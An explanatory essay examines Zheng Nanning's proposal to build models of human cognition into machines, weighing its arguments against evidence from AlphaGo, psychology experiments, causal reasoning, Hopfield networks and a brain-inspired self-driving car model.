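# Zheng Nanning on building models of human cognition into machines

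## What Zheng means by building human cognition into machines

Zheng Nanning is an engineer and computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China. His university profile lists his fields as computer vision, pattern recognition, cognitive computing and the architecture of AI systems. He is also a senior editor of the transport journal of IEEE ITSS, an engineering society. According to the society's page *T-ITS Editorial Board Members*, he graduated from Xi'an Jiaotong in 1975 and received a doctorate from Keio University in Japan in 1985. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him in 1999, and he became president of his university in 2003, according to the biographical database China Vitae. Yu (2026) reported in *Zheng Nanning on Embodied Intelligence* that by July 2026 he had left the presidency and was directing the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics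 and a national key laboratory for human-machine hybrid augmented intelligence.

Zheng uses "hybrid-augmented intelligence", the phrase in the laboratory's name, to mean AI that includes either human participation or a model of human cognition. Zheng, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2017) set out the idea in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, a 27-page survey. It appeared a few months before Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. The survey cites work on the Go program AlphaGo, several papers on IBM's Watson and, for language modelling, a recurrent network from 2010. Its description of what machines cannot do refers to the machines of 2016.

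Zheng and colleagues start from the claim that human life is so uncertain, and the problems people face so open-ended, that no machine could completely replace people, however intelligent it became. They infer that AI should incorporate either human abilities or human-like cognitive models. The claim supports the first option better than the second. If machines can never completely replace people, the obvious remedy is to keep a person involved. In the human-in-the-loop form, a person is part of the running system and judges the cases where the computer returns a low-confidence result, as when a program passes doubtful X-rays to a radiologist. But a machine with a model of human cognition is still a machine, so the starting claim applies to it too. The cognitive-model form therefore needs a separate argument, and the one Zheng and colleagues give starts from the impossibility of writing down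 everything a machine would need to know.

### What the definition covers

Definition 2 in the survey covers software or hardware that mimics the function of the human brain and improves a computer's perception, reasoning and decision-making. The second requirement makes this an engineering goal, so even a simulation that reproduced every psychological finding would not qualify if it didn't improve the computer's performance. A faster algorithm that wasn't based on the study of people would not qualify either.

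The definition leaves a lot of room between those two exclusions because it sets no standard for how close the mimicry has to be. The difficulty has grown since 2017. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Human‒machine augmented intelligence*, observed that researchers were increasingly proposing causal models, intuitive reasoning models and associative memories in the form of deep neural networks. A "model of intuition" built this way can be hard to distinguish from any other neural network trained on data. A reasonable test would require that the designers start from a stated account of how people think, and that removing the part that embodies this account make the machine measurably worse. The definition includes neither requirement, but without something like them almost any successful neural network could count as a success for the cognitive-model form.

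Engineers can try to meet the definition in two ways. One is to formalise a cognitive model and run it on an ordinary computer. A researcher might write down the steps by which a person's glance settles on one object in a cluttered room, and then program them. Only the procedure is modelled on a human. The other way is to copy the brain's structure. Neuromorphic models use artificial neurons that exchange brief pulses, and neuromorphic chips store information close to where they process it, much as synapses do, whereas a conventional computer moves data between a processor and a separate memory. Engineers who take this approach hope that brain-like structure will produce brain-like function. Neuroscientists have long asked how far function follows from structure, and Zheng and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Honey, Thivierge and Sporns, "Can structure predict function in the human brain?"

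The distinction matters for weighing evidence, because a neuromorphic chip's low power use doesn't show whether a formal model of intuition improves a planner, or vice versa. The 2020 project guide for China's national AI programme lists hybrid-augmented intelligence as one of five main directions and gives cognitive computing (common sense, intuitive reasoning, causal analysis) a separate project from those on pulse-based networks and neuromorphic chips. In practice, people also mix the two approaches. Zhang Xu, who heads an institute for intelligence science in Guangdong, told Wang and Cai (2026, *Zhang Xu on Brain-Inspired Intelligence*) about a "brain-like" algorithm that runs on ordinary processors.

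Brain-computer interfaces are also different from the cognitive-model form. They carry signals between a living brain and a machine, so Xue and colleagues place them under the human-in-the-loop form. One of the papers they introduce describes a system that recognises a person's emotions from electrical activity recorded at the scalp, and uses the person's personality traits to guide which parts of the signal its network weighs most heavily. This system needs signals from a user's brain, whereas a machine of the cognitive-model form should work without a person present.

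Later texts have given the form other names. The 2017 label was "cognitive computing based" augmented intelligence, which Xue and colleagues shorten to "CC-HAI" in their 2022 editorial. Zheng did not sign that editorial, though Xue was one of his co-authors in 2017 and works at the same institute. In *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a book chapter from Xi'an Jiaotong and Zhejiang universities, the corresponding category is "brain-inspired HAI". The newer name suggests more emphasis on copying the brain and less on computing with a theory of the mind. The chapter's abstract also defines hybrid augmented intelligence in general as a collaborative system of human and machine. The brain-inspired category fits that definition awkwardly, since such a machine doesn't need a human collaborator.

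A further variant, "human-machine fusion intelligence", appears in *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*. The article calls for human-like cognitive models inside AI systems, but it assigns intuitive judgment and a grasp of context to people and fast computation to machines. In Zheng's cognitive-model form, the machine would supply some of the intuition.

### The argument from incomplete knowledge

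Some months before the survey, Zheng told Lu and Ma (2016), in *AI tech learning to learn in Xi'an*, that getting machines to process incomplete information was one of the main frontiers of AI research. The survey's argument for cognitive models comes from that concern and draws on two problems researchers met when they tried to write common sense as logic.

In the classical approach, a programmer describes each action by its preconditions (what must be true before it can succeed) and its effects (what becomes true afterwards). A planning program then chains actions together until it reaches the goal. This works well in a toy world of coloured blocks, but outside such a world there are too many preconditions and effects for the programmer to list.

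The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition for an action, and even if somebody could, a machine that checked them all first would never act. To start a car, for example, a driver needs the key, some fuel and a charged battery. The exhaust must also be clear, the spark plugs must be in place, and the fuel must not be diesel if the engine burns petrol.

An action's effects are no easier to specify. Someone who carries a bag from the kitchen to the car also moves the phone in its side pocket. The phone then disconnects from the household wifi, and the music it was playing in the living room stops. A rule stating that carrying a bag changes the bag's location covers only the intended result. The difficulty of specifying all the indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

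Drivers start their cars every morning without knowing everything about their situation. They assume that things are normal, notice when something is off, and revise that assumption. Human brains therefore have some way of acting well on incomplete knowledge, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that machines should use it too.

The first two premises are sound, and AI researchers had accepted them for decades. The premise about people needs a qualification, because human shortcuts also produce systematic errors. The survey's reference list includes Tversky and Kahneman's work on the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a more general one that includes it. A faithful copy of human judgment would reproduce such errors, so designers have to choose what to borrow, and the fact that people do something is not enough reason to copy it.

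The larger weakness is in the last step. Brains cope with incomplete knowledge, which shows that coping is possible, but not that imitating brains is the only way or the best way to do it. Zheng and colleagues themselves cite a counterexample, the work of the logician Michael Thielscher, who approached both the ramification and qualification problems with formal logic. For ramifications, he added causal rules that link one effect to another. The program works out an action's direct effect, then applies the rules repeatedly to derive the indirect effects. For qualifications, his program assumes by default that nothing abnormal stands in the way. If an action fails, it can withdraw the assumption and look for an explanation. He applied the method, which uses no theory of the brain, to the high-level control of robots. But a person still has to write the rules, so the worry about open-ended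 environments still applies to that part of the problem.

Large language models cast further doubt on the same step, because they acquire much of their everyday knowledge without anyone writing rules for it. When asked what might stop a car from starting, a model will list flat batteries, blocked exhausts and the wrong fuel, though no programmer entered such a list. In the July 2026 lecture that Yu reported, Zheng explained that a model trained only to predict the next word or word fragment has to learn grammar, meaning, knowledge and patterns of reasoning to predict well, and that more complex abilities emerge as the scale grows. He also held that such a model does not understand the world as people do. He attributed its hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, to its reliance on statistical correlation and its lack of causal reasoning.

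If that account is right, a training goal that includes no theory of human cognition has produced much of what cognitive models were meant to provide in the 2017 argument. A defender of Zheng could reply that language models are neural networks, which began as simplified models of nerve cells. That is a fair point, and it supports the weaker conclusion that engineers do well to take hints from brains. But it does little to support the stronger conclusion that they should embed a model of human cognition in machines, since nobody built the transformer by formalising how people think.

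Zheng still holds the stronger version. In an August 2026 newspaper article, *Embodied Intelligence, Growing Up in the Physical World*, Zheng (2026) argued for modelling the informational, physical and cognitive domains jointly, so that machines gradually acquire an overall cognitive structure closer to a human's. He emphasises reliability, complaining that current models make judgments that sound plausible in language but fail in the physical world. Reliability is a more defensible reason for building in such structure than the one given in the survey. Experiments could also test whether the structure improves reliability, by comparing how often machines with and without it fail at the same task.

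Efficiency is another reason to imitate brains, and it does not depend on the two logical problems. Zhang Xu told Wang and Cai that brain-inspired models can be faster than existing AI, use less energy, run on smaller computers and retain what they have learned after training. He added that the technology was still in research and development. The interview contains no measurements, so for now these claims are a developer's description of his own project. If measurements confirmed the low power consumption, that would be a reason to copy the brain's efficiency, but it would not show whether human-like reasoning leads to better decisions.

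### Six components and a loop

The survey's framework for cognitive computing has six components: perception, attention, understanding, verifying, planning and evaluating. They work together in a cycle in which the system predicts, observes and corrects itself.

A household robot sent to fetch a mug illustrates the process, though the example is not from the survey. Perception registers shapes and colours across the kitchen. Attention narrows the search to the worktop, where mugs usually stand, and understanding identifies a pale cylinder there as probably a mug. The robot therefore predicts a handle, perhaps on the far side, and moves its camera to look. Verifying compares the new view with the prediction. If there is no handle, the object may be a drinking glass, and the interpretation has to change. Planning picks a grip suited to glass or resumes the search for a mug. Evaluating then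 checks whether the result met the original request, and the answer feeds into the next round.

The loop is directly relevant to the qualification problem because a system built this way can act on a provisional guess without a complete list of preconditions. It can then use any mismatch between prediction and observation to find what the guess left out. However, some mistakes do damage before the system corrects them, which is less tolerable with a car than with a mug.

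The framework is a plausible but very general description of human thinking. Engineers have used the cycle of predicting, observing and correcting since long before anyone spoke of hybrid-augmented intelligence. The Kalman filter, a 1960 method for tracking a moving object through noisy measurements, predicts where the object will be, takes a measurement, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between the two. Nobody considers it a model of the human mind. A machine could implement all six components and resemble human cognition no more closely than a radar tracker does. Any real resemblance depends on how the system decides where to look first, what it bases its predictions on, and which past experience it uses. Zheng and colleagues use intuitive reasoning, causal models and memory for these functions.

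## Intuition, causal models and memory as working parts

### Intuition as a place to start

In the cognitive-model form, intuitive reasoning determines where the machine looks first. Zheng and colleagues divide it into three processes. Selective encoding picks out the relevant information, selective combination joins separate pieces into a whole, and selective comparison relates the result to past experience. Similarly, a mechanic test-driving a customer's car might ignore a squeaking seat but notice a rattle that comes only with braking (encoding), connect it with a slight pull to the left (combination), and remember an earlier car with a loose brake caliper (comparison). The mechanic then checks the caliper first, which saves inspecting the rest of the car if the guess is right.

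Comparison requires stored experience in a usable form. For places, Zheng proposes the cognitive map, an internal model of the surroundings that records objects, their relations, distances and times. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats in a maze learn something like its layout, and not just a sequence of turns. Unlike memorised turns, a map lets someone work out a detour when a familiar corridor is closed. Zheng's group has tried to give cars a map of this kind.

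The survey also gives intuition a more exact, computational role. Many problems in AI amount to finding the input that minimizes a function, such as the error of a prediction or the resources a plan uses. Gradient descent, a common method, measures the slope at the current position, takes a step downhill and repeats. With small steps it ends at the bottom of the valley it started in, called a local minimum, even if a deeper valley exists elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues propose that intuition supplies a good starting point, which makes the search less likely to end in a poor local minimum.

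A function with two valleys illustrates this, though the example is not from the survey. Take f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² + x, whose slope is 4x³ − 8x + 1. At x = 2 the slope is 17, so descent in small steps moves left and stops near x = 1.35, where f is about −2.62. At x = −2 the slope is −15, so the same procedure moves right and stops near x = −1.47, where f is about −5.44. This is the global minimum, the function's lowest value.

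The ridge between the valleys is at about x = 0.13, and any start to the left of it leads to the global minimum. An intuition can therefore be quite inaccurate and still be useful, as long as it falls to the left of the ridge. But random restarts are a simple alternative that requires no theory of intuition. A starting point picked at random between −2 and 2 has about a 53% chance of falling on the left, so five independent tries will find the global minimum about 98% of the time. Random restarts become impractical when a problem has so many variables that the good valleys take up a tiny share of the space, and an experienced guess would be much more useful there.

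### AlphaGo with and without human games

The survey's chief example of machine intuition is AlphaGo. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program can't examine every continuation or rely on random tries. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described how AlphaGo reduces the search with two neural networks. They trained one of these, the policy network, to predict the next move, using 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. It picked the expert's move 57% of the time on positions kept out of the training data.

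The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results and did badly on new positions. They solved this by generating another 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself.

A tree search combines the two networks. At each step of a simulated game, it chooses the move with the highest sum of the average result of earlier simulations through that move and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. This favors moves a strong human might play, but the bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search also tries less obvious moves. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. When the search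 ends, the program plays the move it tried most often.

It is reasonable to compare the policy network to a player's sense of which moves deserve attention, and the value network to a feeling for who is ahead. AlphaGo supports the broad claim that learned judgment can make an otherwise hopeless search feasible, but it doesn't illustrate the narrower claim about local minima very well. Its search always starts from the current board, and the networks influence every step after that. The shrinking bonus is what keeps the search from settling too early on an inferior move.

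One of the 2016 results suggested that the judgment should also be human. Silver and colleagues improved a copy of the policy network through self-play. Without any search, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the original was better at guiding the search. They suggested this was because people pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play optimises for the single best one.

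This advantage disappeared within two years. In October 2017, after the survey had appeared, the same laboratory announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that its only input was the stones on the board, whereas earlier versions had used some features engineers had designed by hand. AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random. For every move it ran a search, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice, and training then adjusted the network to match the search. The improved network made later searches stronger.

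Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In a comparison that bears directly on Zheng's argument, they also trained a second network with the same architecture to predict expert human moves. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it at Go within 24 hours.

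AlphaGo Zero needed search as well as fast judgment to play at its best. A larger version of the program scored 5,185 on the Elo scale with search, but 3,055 when its network alone chose the move it rated most probable. A 200-point gap on this scale corresponds to a 75% chance of winning for the higher-rated player. The combination of quick judgment and slower checking is the best-supported part of the survey's account. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended this approach to two more games.

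Zheng could reply that AlphaGo Zero also has intuition, acquired from its own games, since he uses the word to mean a fast judgment from experience. By that definition, a delivery planner that learns from old routes which ones to try first also has intuition, as does nearly any learned system that guides a search. The term would exclude little besides blind search and hand-written rules, and it would describe what a component does without implying any resemblance to people. If learning from human games were what mattered, removing it should have made the machine worse, but the machine got better when engineers removed it.

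### Whether intuition is more accurate

Zheng and colleagues also recommend intuition because, they say, intuitive judgments are on average more accurate than other judgments. They cite *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* by Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), but those experiments measured something narrower. Participants solved short puzzles and then reported whether each answer had come as a sudden insight or through step-by-step thought. In one puzzle, they had to find a word that forms a compound with each of "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). They had 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle, according to Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*. In the linguistic experiment, 94% of insight answers were correct, against 78% of analytic ones. With scrambled pictures, the figures were 78% and 42%.

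These percentages count only the puzzles that people answered. Someone waiting for an insight that never came ran out of time and gave no answer, while someone working analytically often guessed before the deadline. In the linguistic puzzles, 34% of answers in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier answers, and most of the late errors came from analytic thinking. Salvi and colleagues gave much the same explanation, saying that an insight arrives only when an unconscious process is complete, while an analytic answer can be a guess from reasoning that stopped too soon. The results don't show that a person who relied on insight would solve more puzzles in total.

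The finding seems solid for puzzles of this type. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* includes the same comparison for three kinds of word puzzle, with more than 400 participants for each. In one, 63% of insight answers were correct, compared with 38% of analytic answers. The feeling of being right is less dependable. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, contrasted Salvi's result with earlier work by Janet Metcalfe, whose participants often felt close to a solution just before giving a plausible wrong answer.

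Insight also differs from the intuition proposed in the survey. An insight in these experiments is a finished answer that comes at the end of a search, while the survey's intuition comes at the beginning and indicates where to search. Salvi's team didn't measure whether people's first hunches were good places to start. The confusion may come from the survey's three processes, which the psychologists Janet Davidson and Robert Sternberg proposed in the 1980s as a theory of insight.

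The conjunction fallacy is evidence to the contrary. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman named Linda, who is outspoken and concerned about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it because they judged by resemblance and Linda's description fits a feminist.

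Experience in the subject didn't prevent the error, which matters because experience is supposed to make Zheng's kind of intuition reliable. Tversky and Kahneman gave practising physicians cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% of the physicians' rankings put an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Training in statistics did help. Among graduate students with several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version of the Linda problem.

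Critics object that "probable" has several everyday meanings, and that the error becomes much rarer when the question is about frequencies. The wording probably explains some of the answers. But Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test without the word "probable". They offered people $25 if the sequence of colours they chose came up in rolls of a die, and 65% of those playing for real money chose a sequence that contained another option, which was shorter and therefore more likely.

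People's sudden answers to puzzles with one checkable solution are often right, but their quick judgments of probability can be wrong in a consistent direction, so this evidence doesn't support a general claim that intuition is more accurate. The errors in probability judgment matter more to a designer, because a search that starts from whatever looks most typical will tend to start in the wrong region whenever the typical answer is wrong. More human experience won't necessarily fix this.

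### Causal models

Once a machine has selected where to look, it has to predict what it will find, and Zheng and colleagues use causal models for this. They distinguish physical causality, as when a glass breaks because it hit the floor, from social causality, as when the guest who dropped it apologises because he thinks the host is upset. A machine can predict the break from knowledge of objects and forces, but to predict the apology it has to guess what the guest believes and wants.

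The survey describes two basic patterns, or schemas. In the common-cause schema, one cause has several effects, as when flu produces a fever and a cough. A fever then makes a cough more likely, because it suggests flu. But if a doctor already knows the patient has flu, and flu produces the two symptoms independently, the fever gives no further information about the cough. In the common-effect schema, several causes can produce the same effect. For example, either rain or a sprinkler can wet a pavement.

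In the common-effect schema, once the effect is observed, learning that one cause occurred can make the other less likely, as a small calculation shows (it is not from the survey either). Suppose rain and the sprinkler are independent, each has a probability of 0.1, and either one always wets the pavement, but nothing else does. The probability that neither occurs is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the pavement is wet with probability 0.19. Somebody who sees a wet pavement should raise the probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain returns to 0.1, because the sprinkler fully accounts for the water. Statisticians call this "explaining away". People reason this way all the time, and a machine that interprets scenes needs to do so as well.

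However, none of that arithmetic needs a causal model. A table of how often rain, sprinkler and wet pavement occur together would give the same 0.53 and the same return to 0.1. The table and the causal model differ when somebody acts on the pavement. If a neighbour empties a bucket over it, the pavement is just as wet as before, but the probability of rain stays at 0.1. The table has no way to distinguish finding the pavement wet from making it wet. A causal graph makes that distinction because its arrows run from rain to pavement, so wetting the pavement has no effect on the weather.

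The survey doesn't explain how a machine would reason about interventions like the bucket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others had worked out rules for this well before 2017, but those rules mostly start from a graph that somebody has already drawn. The survey also leaves open how the machine would learn the graph, which is the harder problem. Given enough data and no hidden causes, a program can detect the pattern that a common effect leaves in data. For example, rain and sprinkler are unrelated over all days, but related on days when the pavement is wet.

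Common causes leave no such trace. The pattern of dependence among flu, fever and cough would be the same if fever caused flu and flu caused the cough. A program couldn't distinguish the two graphs from that pattern alone, however many patients it observed. It would need an experiment, the order of events, or knowledge from elsewhere. People have all three, and a machine that could use them as well as a child does would be a real advance. The survey identifies this ability but doesn't give a method for it.

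### Memory that works by association

Intuition and causal models both depend on memory, because intuition compares the present with the past and causal models are built from past experience. Human memory is largely associative, so a few notes can bring back a whole song. A conventional computer retrieves an item by its address. To find the stored item most similar to a new one, it may have to move many items from memory to the processor and compare them there. Zheng and colleagues therefore regard the separation of storage and processing as an obstacle to associative memory.

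Two systems from DeepMind, the laboratory behind AlphaGo, show how far engineers got without removing the separation. Alex Graves and colleagues introduced the neural Turing machine in 2014. It joins a neural network, the controller, to a memory, which is a table of numbers. To read, the controller produces a key, and the system weights each row by how closely it matches that key. The weights add up to 1, and the read returns the weighted average of the rows. To write, the system erases part of each row and then adds new content, both in proportion to the weights. Because every step is gradual, ordinary training can adjust the whole system, including what it stores and where. The controller can also move to neighbouring rows, which helps it copy sequences.

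Their differentiable neural computer of 2016 added a record of which memory rows were free, so new content need not overwrite something that was still in use. It also recorded the order in which it filled the rows, so it could replay events in sequence. After training on random networks of points and connections, it could plan routes on the London Underground.

Both systems retrieve by similarity, and both ran on ordinary computers. Their designers deliberately kept the memory separate from the network that did the processing. With this separation, retrieval takes more time and energy as the table grows, because the system compares a key with every row, but associative memory still works.

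Hopfield networks are stronger evidence for the same point. The physicist John Hopfield described them in 1982 as a model of associative memory. The network starts from a partial or noisy pattern and updates itself repeatedly until it stops changing. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) explains that the final state is either one of the stored examples or a mixture of several. The original networks could hold only about 14 patterns for every 100 artificial neurons. Modern versions hold far more, and their capacity often grows exponentially.

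A modern Hopfield network measures the similarity between its current state and each stored pattern, turns these similarities into weights, and replaces its state with the weighted average of the patterns. A setting, usually written β, controls how strongly the closest match dominates. If two patterns have similarities of 3 and 1, then with β = 1 the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the result is a blend of the two. With β = 4 the first pattern gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the network recalls it almost perfectly.

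This is also how attention works in a transformer. For each word or word fragment, the model forms a query, compares it with a key for each fragment it can attend to, and averages the fragments' contents, weighted by similarity. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) proves that the Hopfield update rule is the transformer's attention mechanism. The match is exact for a simple case, with a single attention unit and without the learned transformations that real models apply to their inputs, but today's language models still perform something very close to associative recall at every layer. Associative memory has therefore become one of the most widely used operations in AI, even though it runs on chips that keep memory separate from processors and constantly move data between them.

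Zheng could claim some credit here, because the proof confirms that associative memory was worth having. But it came three years after the transformer, so it can't have guided the design. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) better supports the cognitive-model form. It starts from a more general Hopfield network, of which ordinary attention is a limiting case, and derives a new kind of attention layer that passes information about attention scores from one layer to the next. The modified transformer had better-behaved attention weights. In this case a theory of memory came first and led to a specific change in the machine, although the theory is now some distance from anything psychologists have measured in people.

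Zheng and colleagues pair memory with "knowledge evolution", in which what a machine knows changes as it meets new cases. A transformer's attention doesn't provide this by itself, because it retrieves from the text in front of the model without changing the trained network. AlphaGo Zero did show something like this during training. Silver and colleagues found that it discovered corner sequences that are standard in human play, favoured one of them at around 47 hours, and later replaced it with a previously unknown variation. It mastered "ladders", a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early, only much later. AlphaGo Zero's knowledge evolved without a model of human memory, but every game of Go ends with a clear winner, and that result could be used to select which knowledge to keep. A household robot or a car rarely gets such clear feedback on what it has learned.

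## Visual cognitive computing and the self-driving car

Visual cognitive computing bases methods for processing images on how people see. According to *The New Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Xi'an Jiaotong University's research collection, the cognitive computing of sights and sounds is the core of research on the next generation of AI. Chinese researchers had been working on it for almost a decade before the 2017 survey appeared and had chosen a driverless car to test it.

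### A research plan with a car as its test

In 2008 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a government funding body, began a major research plan on the "cognitive computing of visual and auditory information". According to the plan's *2008 Project Guide*, computers could already process images, speech and text, but far less well than people. Researchers were therefore to base new computing methods on the mechanisms of human sight and hearing.

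The plan had three core questions. The first was how to extract basic features from sights and sounds, represent them and combine them into a whole. The second was how a machine can learn from perceptual data and understand it. The third was how to process several kinds of input together, as people do when they listen to a speaker in a noisy room and watch the speaker's lips.

Some of the work followed the cognitive-model form in its proper order, starting with a psychological account of people and then applying it to a machine. The 2008 guide called for a project on what attention selects when a person drives. Applicants were to develop a theory in which attention selects whole objects, use brain imaging to look for its neural basis, and then apply the theory to a driverless car's perception.

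To meet its final targets, the car had to drive about 5 km in a city, including merging into traffic and parking between other cars. On motorways it had to cover about 2,000 km with human intervention on less than 3% of the distance, and on country roads about 200 km with less than 4%.

By June 2014 the National Natural Science Foundation of China had funded 59 small exploratory projects, 23 larger ones and 2 that integrated the results, according to its *2014 Project Guide*. New cognitive models now needed a clear basis in biology, and researchers had to verify them in one of the integration projects. One integration project, *Key technologies and integrated verification platform for autonomous driving vehicles*, ran from 2013 to 2016. Wang (2017), in *AI and Intelligent Vehicles Future Challenge (IVFC) in China*, put the cost of the whole plan at about $27 million from 2008 to 2017. The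 foundation also held a driverless-car contest every year from 2009, and in 2014 teams that wanted funding for a vehicle had to enter it.

Zheng edited the book that reports on the plan, *Cognitive Computing of Visual and Auditory Information* (2022), and the plan's website had a Xi'an Jiaotong address. In its description of the 2023 international edition, the publisher credits the plan with "landmark results" in cognitive mechanisms and models and with creating two competition platforms. The book's list of achievements includes a theory of object-based attention, traffic-sign recognition and brain-computer interfaces.

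In July 2011 a driverless car travelled 286 km from Changsha to Wuhan. People drove about 2.1 km of that, or 0.75%, which was well inside the 3% limit, though the trip was a seventh of the target length. A long drive or a contest tests the whole vehicle. A car can finish first because it has a better laser scanner or a more accurate map, so a good result doesn't show that the cognitive models helped.

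### One traffic scene, step by step

The foundation also helped to pay for a driving model from Zheng's group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Brain Inspired Cognitive Model with Attention for Self-Driving Cars* as an improvement on two existing designs. In perception-driven systems, software first builds a detailed description of the road, and then a planner uses it to guide the car, with the help of precise maps, satellite positioning and hand-written rules. Such systems could handle difficult tasks but couldn't learn to drive from experience. In end-to-end systems, a neural network learns to go straight from the camera image to the steering angle by copying human drivers. Chen and colleagues objected that nobody could tell these networks where to go and that they made no use of what had happened a moment earlier.

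Their alternative has three parts. A convolutional network, which detects visual patterns by sliding small filters over an image, stands for the visual cortex. A cognitive map describes the road, the car and the route. A recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, stands for the motor cortex and steers the car.

Suppose the car is in the middle of three lanes, each 3.5 m wide. The navigation system tells it to stay in its lane, but there is a slow van ahead and the left lane is clear. (The scene and some of the numbers below are made up, but the steps are those of the model.)

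Three cameras on the roof each cover one lane. For each image, the convolutional network outputs five numbers. Four define the lines of the left and right lane boundaries, and the fifth is how high in the image the nearest obstacle in that lane appears. Chen and colleagues left out the usual boxes around other vehicles, because a driver mainly needs to know whether something is in the lane and how far away it is.

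Simple geometry then turns pixels into metres. On a flat road, the distance to an obstacle is f × H / p, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is its height above the road, and p is how many pixels below the horizon the obstacle touches the ground. With f = 160 and H = 1.8 m, a van that touches the ground 12 pixels below the horizon is 24 m away. Pixel errors matter more at longer range. At 6 pixels the van would be 48 m away, and at 5 pixels 58 m, so a one-pixel error changes the estimate by 10 m.

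If the safety distance is 30 m, the van is too close, so the program checks the left lane, finds it clear and sets the intention to "change to left". It would have checked the right lane if the left were blocked, and braked if both were. The target is now the centre of the left lane, 3.5 m to the side.

The cognitive map combines all of this with the car's speed and other readings. The recurrent network receives the maps from 20 successive time steps, compresses each into 16 numbers, passes them through three layers of memory cells and outputs one steering angle. A separate set of traffic rules determines the speed. The cycle repeats until the car has crossed the line, and the intention then returns to "stay in lane".

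### How much of this comes from the brain

The decision to change lanes is the least human part of the model. It comes from a short list of if-then rules of the kind that Chen and colleagues criticised in perception-driven systems. The rules compare distances but do not account for the van's speed. They also make the car brake when the navigation system calls for a left turn into an occupied lane, even if the car's own lane is empty. A human driver would usually carry on and wait for a gap.

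The "visual cortex" also has an engineering origin. Chen and colleagues took the configuration of its five convolutional layers from DAVE-2, Nvidia's 2016 end-to-end driving network and one of the systems they wanted to improve on. They justified this by comparing such networks with the first 100 milliseconds of human vision, when signals pass through a series of brain areas. The comparison is reasonable, but it applies equally to DAVE-2.

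For the "motor cortex" they relied on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's argument that all regions of the cortex have a similar structure. They reasoned that since recurrent networks work well on video and language, these networks should also be able to plan and steer. This is a reason to try a recurrent network, but it doesn't explain how people steer.

"Attention" in this model refers to the gates of a standard memory cell called an LSTM. At each step, the cell multiplies its old content by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a share of the new input. If that number is always 0.9, about 35% of an item is left after ten steps, compared with 0.1% if it is always 0.5. The network learns during training when to keep old content and when to forget it. The cell can then favour some moments over others, which is a little like attention, but any network with LSTM cells can do this.

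The cognitive map is the most distinctive part, because it lets the system take in directions from navigation. It also makes the system easier to inspect, since an engineer can see where the program places the van. But an end-to-end network can take directions without such a map. Later in 2017, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues, in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, used commands such as "turn left" to select which branch of a network did the steering. The use of earlier moments wasn't new either. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 end-to-end network, by Xu and others, that used the vehicle's previous states.

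### The tests

The group recorded more than ten hours of driving in a modified Chery Tiggo, in daylight and darkness and in varied weather. People marked the lanes and obstacles in 43,621 images. The car also logged the driver's steering and pedal use.

To test perception, Chen and colleagues compared the free road the network detected in recorded images with the free road people had marked. They measured precision, the share of pixels labelled free that were free, and recall, the share of free pixels that the network detected. On city roads, precision was 98.2% and recall was 97.5%. Recall was lowest, at 92.0%, for the left lane on motorways, where precision was 99.5%. Most errors there were free road that the network missed, which is safer than driving into a space that isn't free.

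The baseline for lane boundaries was a 2016 method by Nan, Wei, Xu and Zheng that used explicit knowledge of how lanes behave in space and time. Zheng was an author of both the baseline and the method compared with it.

| Scene | Chen and colleagues | Nan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Moderate city traffic | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Heavy city traffic | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| Difficult lighting | 95.8% | 100.0% |
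| Night | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| Rain and snow | 87.1% | 47.3% |

The new network was far better in rain and snow but clearly worse at night. It was also about three to six times faster, processing around 90 images a second, which Chen and colleagues attribute to running it in parallel on a graphics processor. The result is useful for lane detection but provides little evidence about brains. The older method had more built-in knowledge of roads, and it did better in three of the six scenes. The comparison also has no recall figures, so a method that missed many boundaries could still have scored well.

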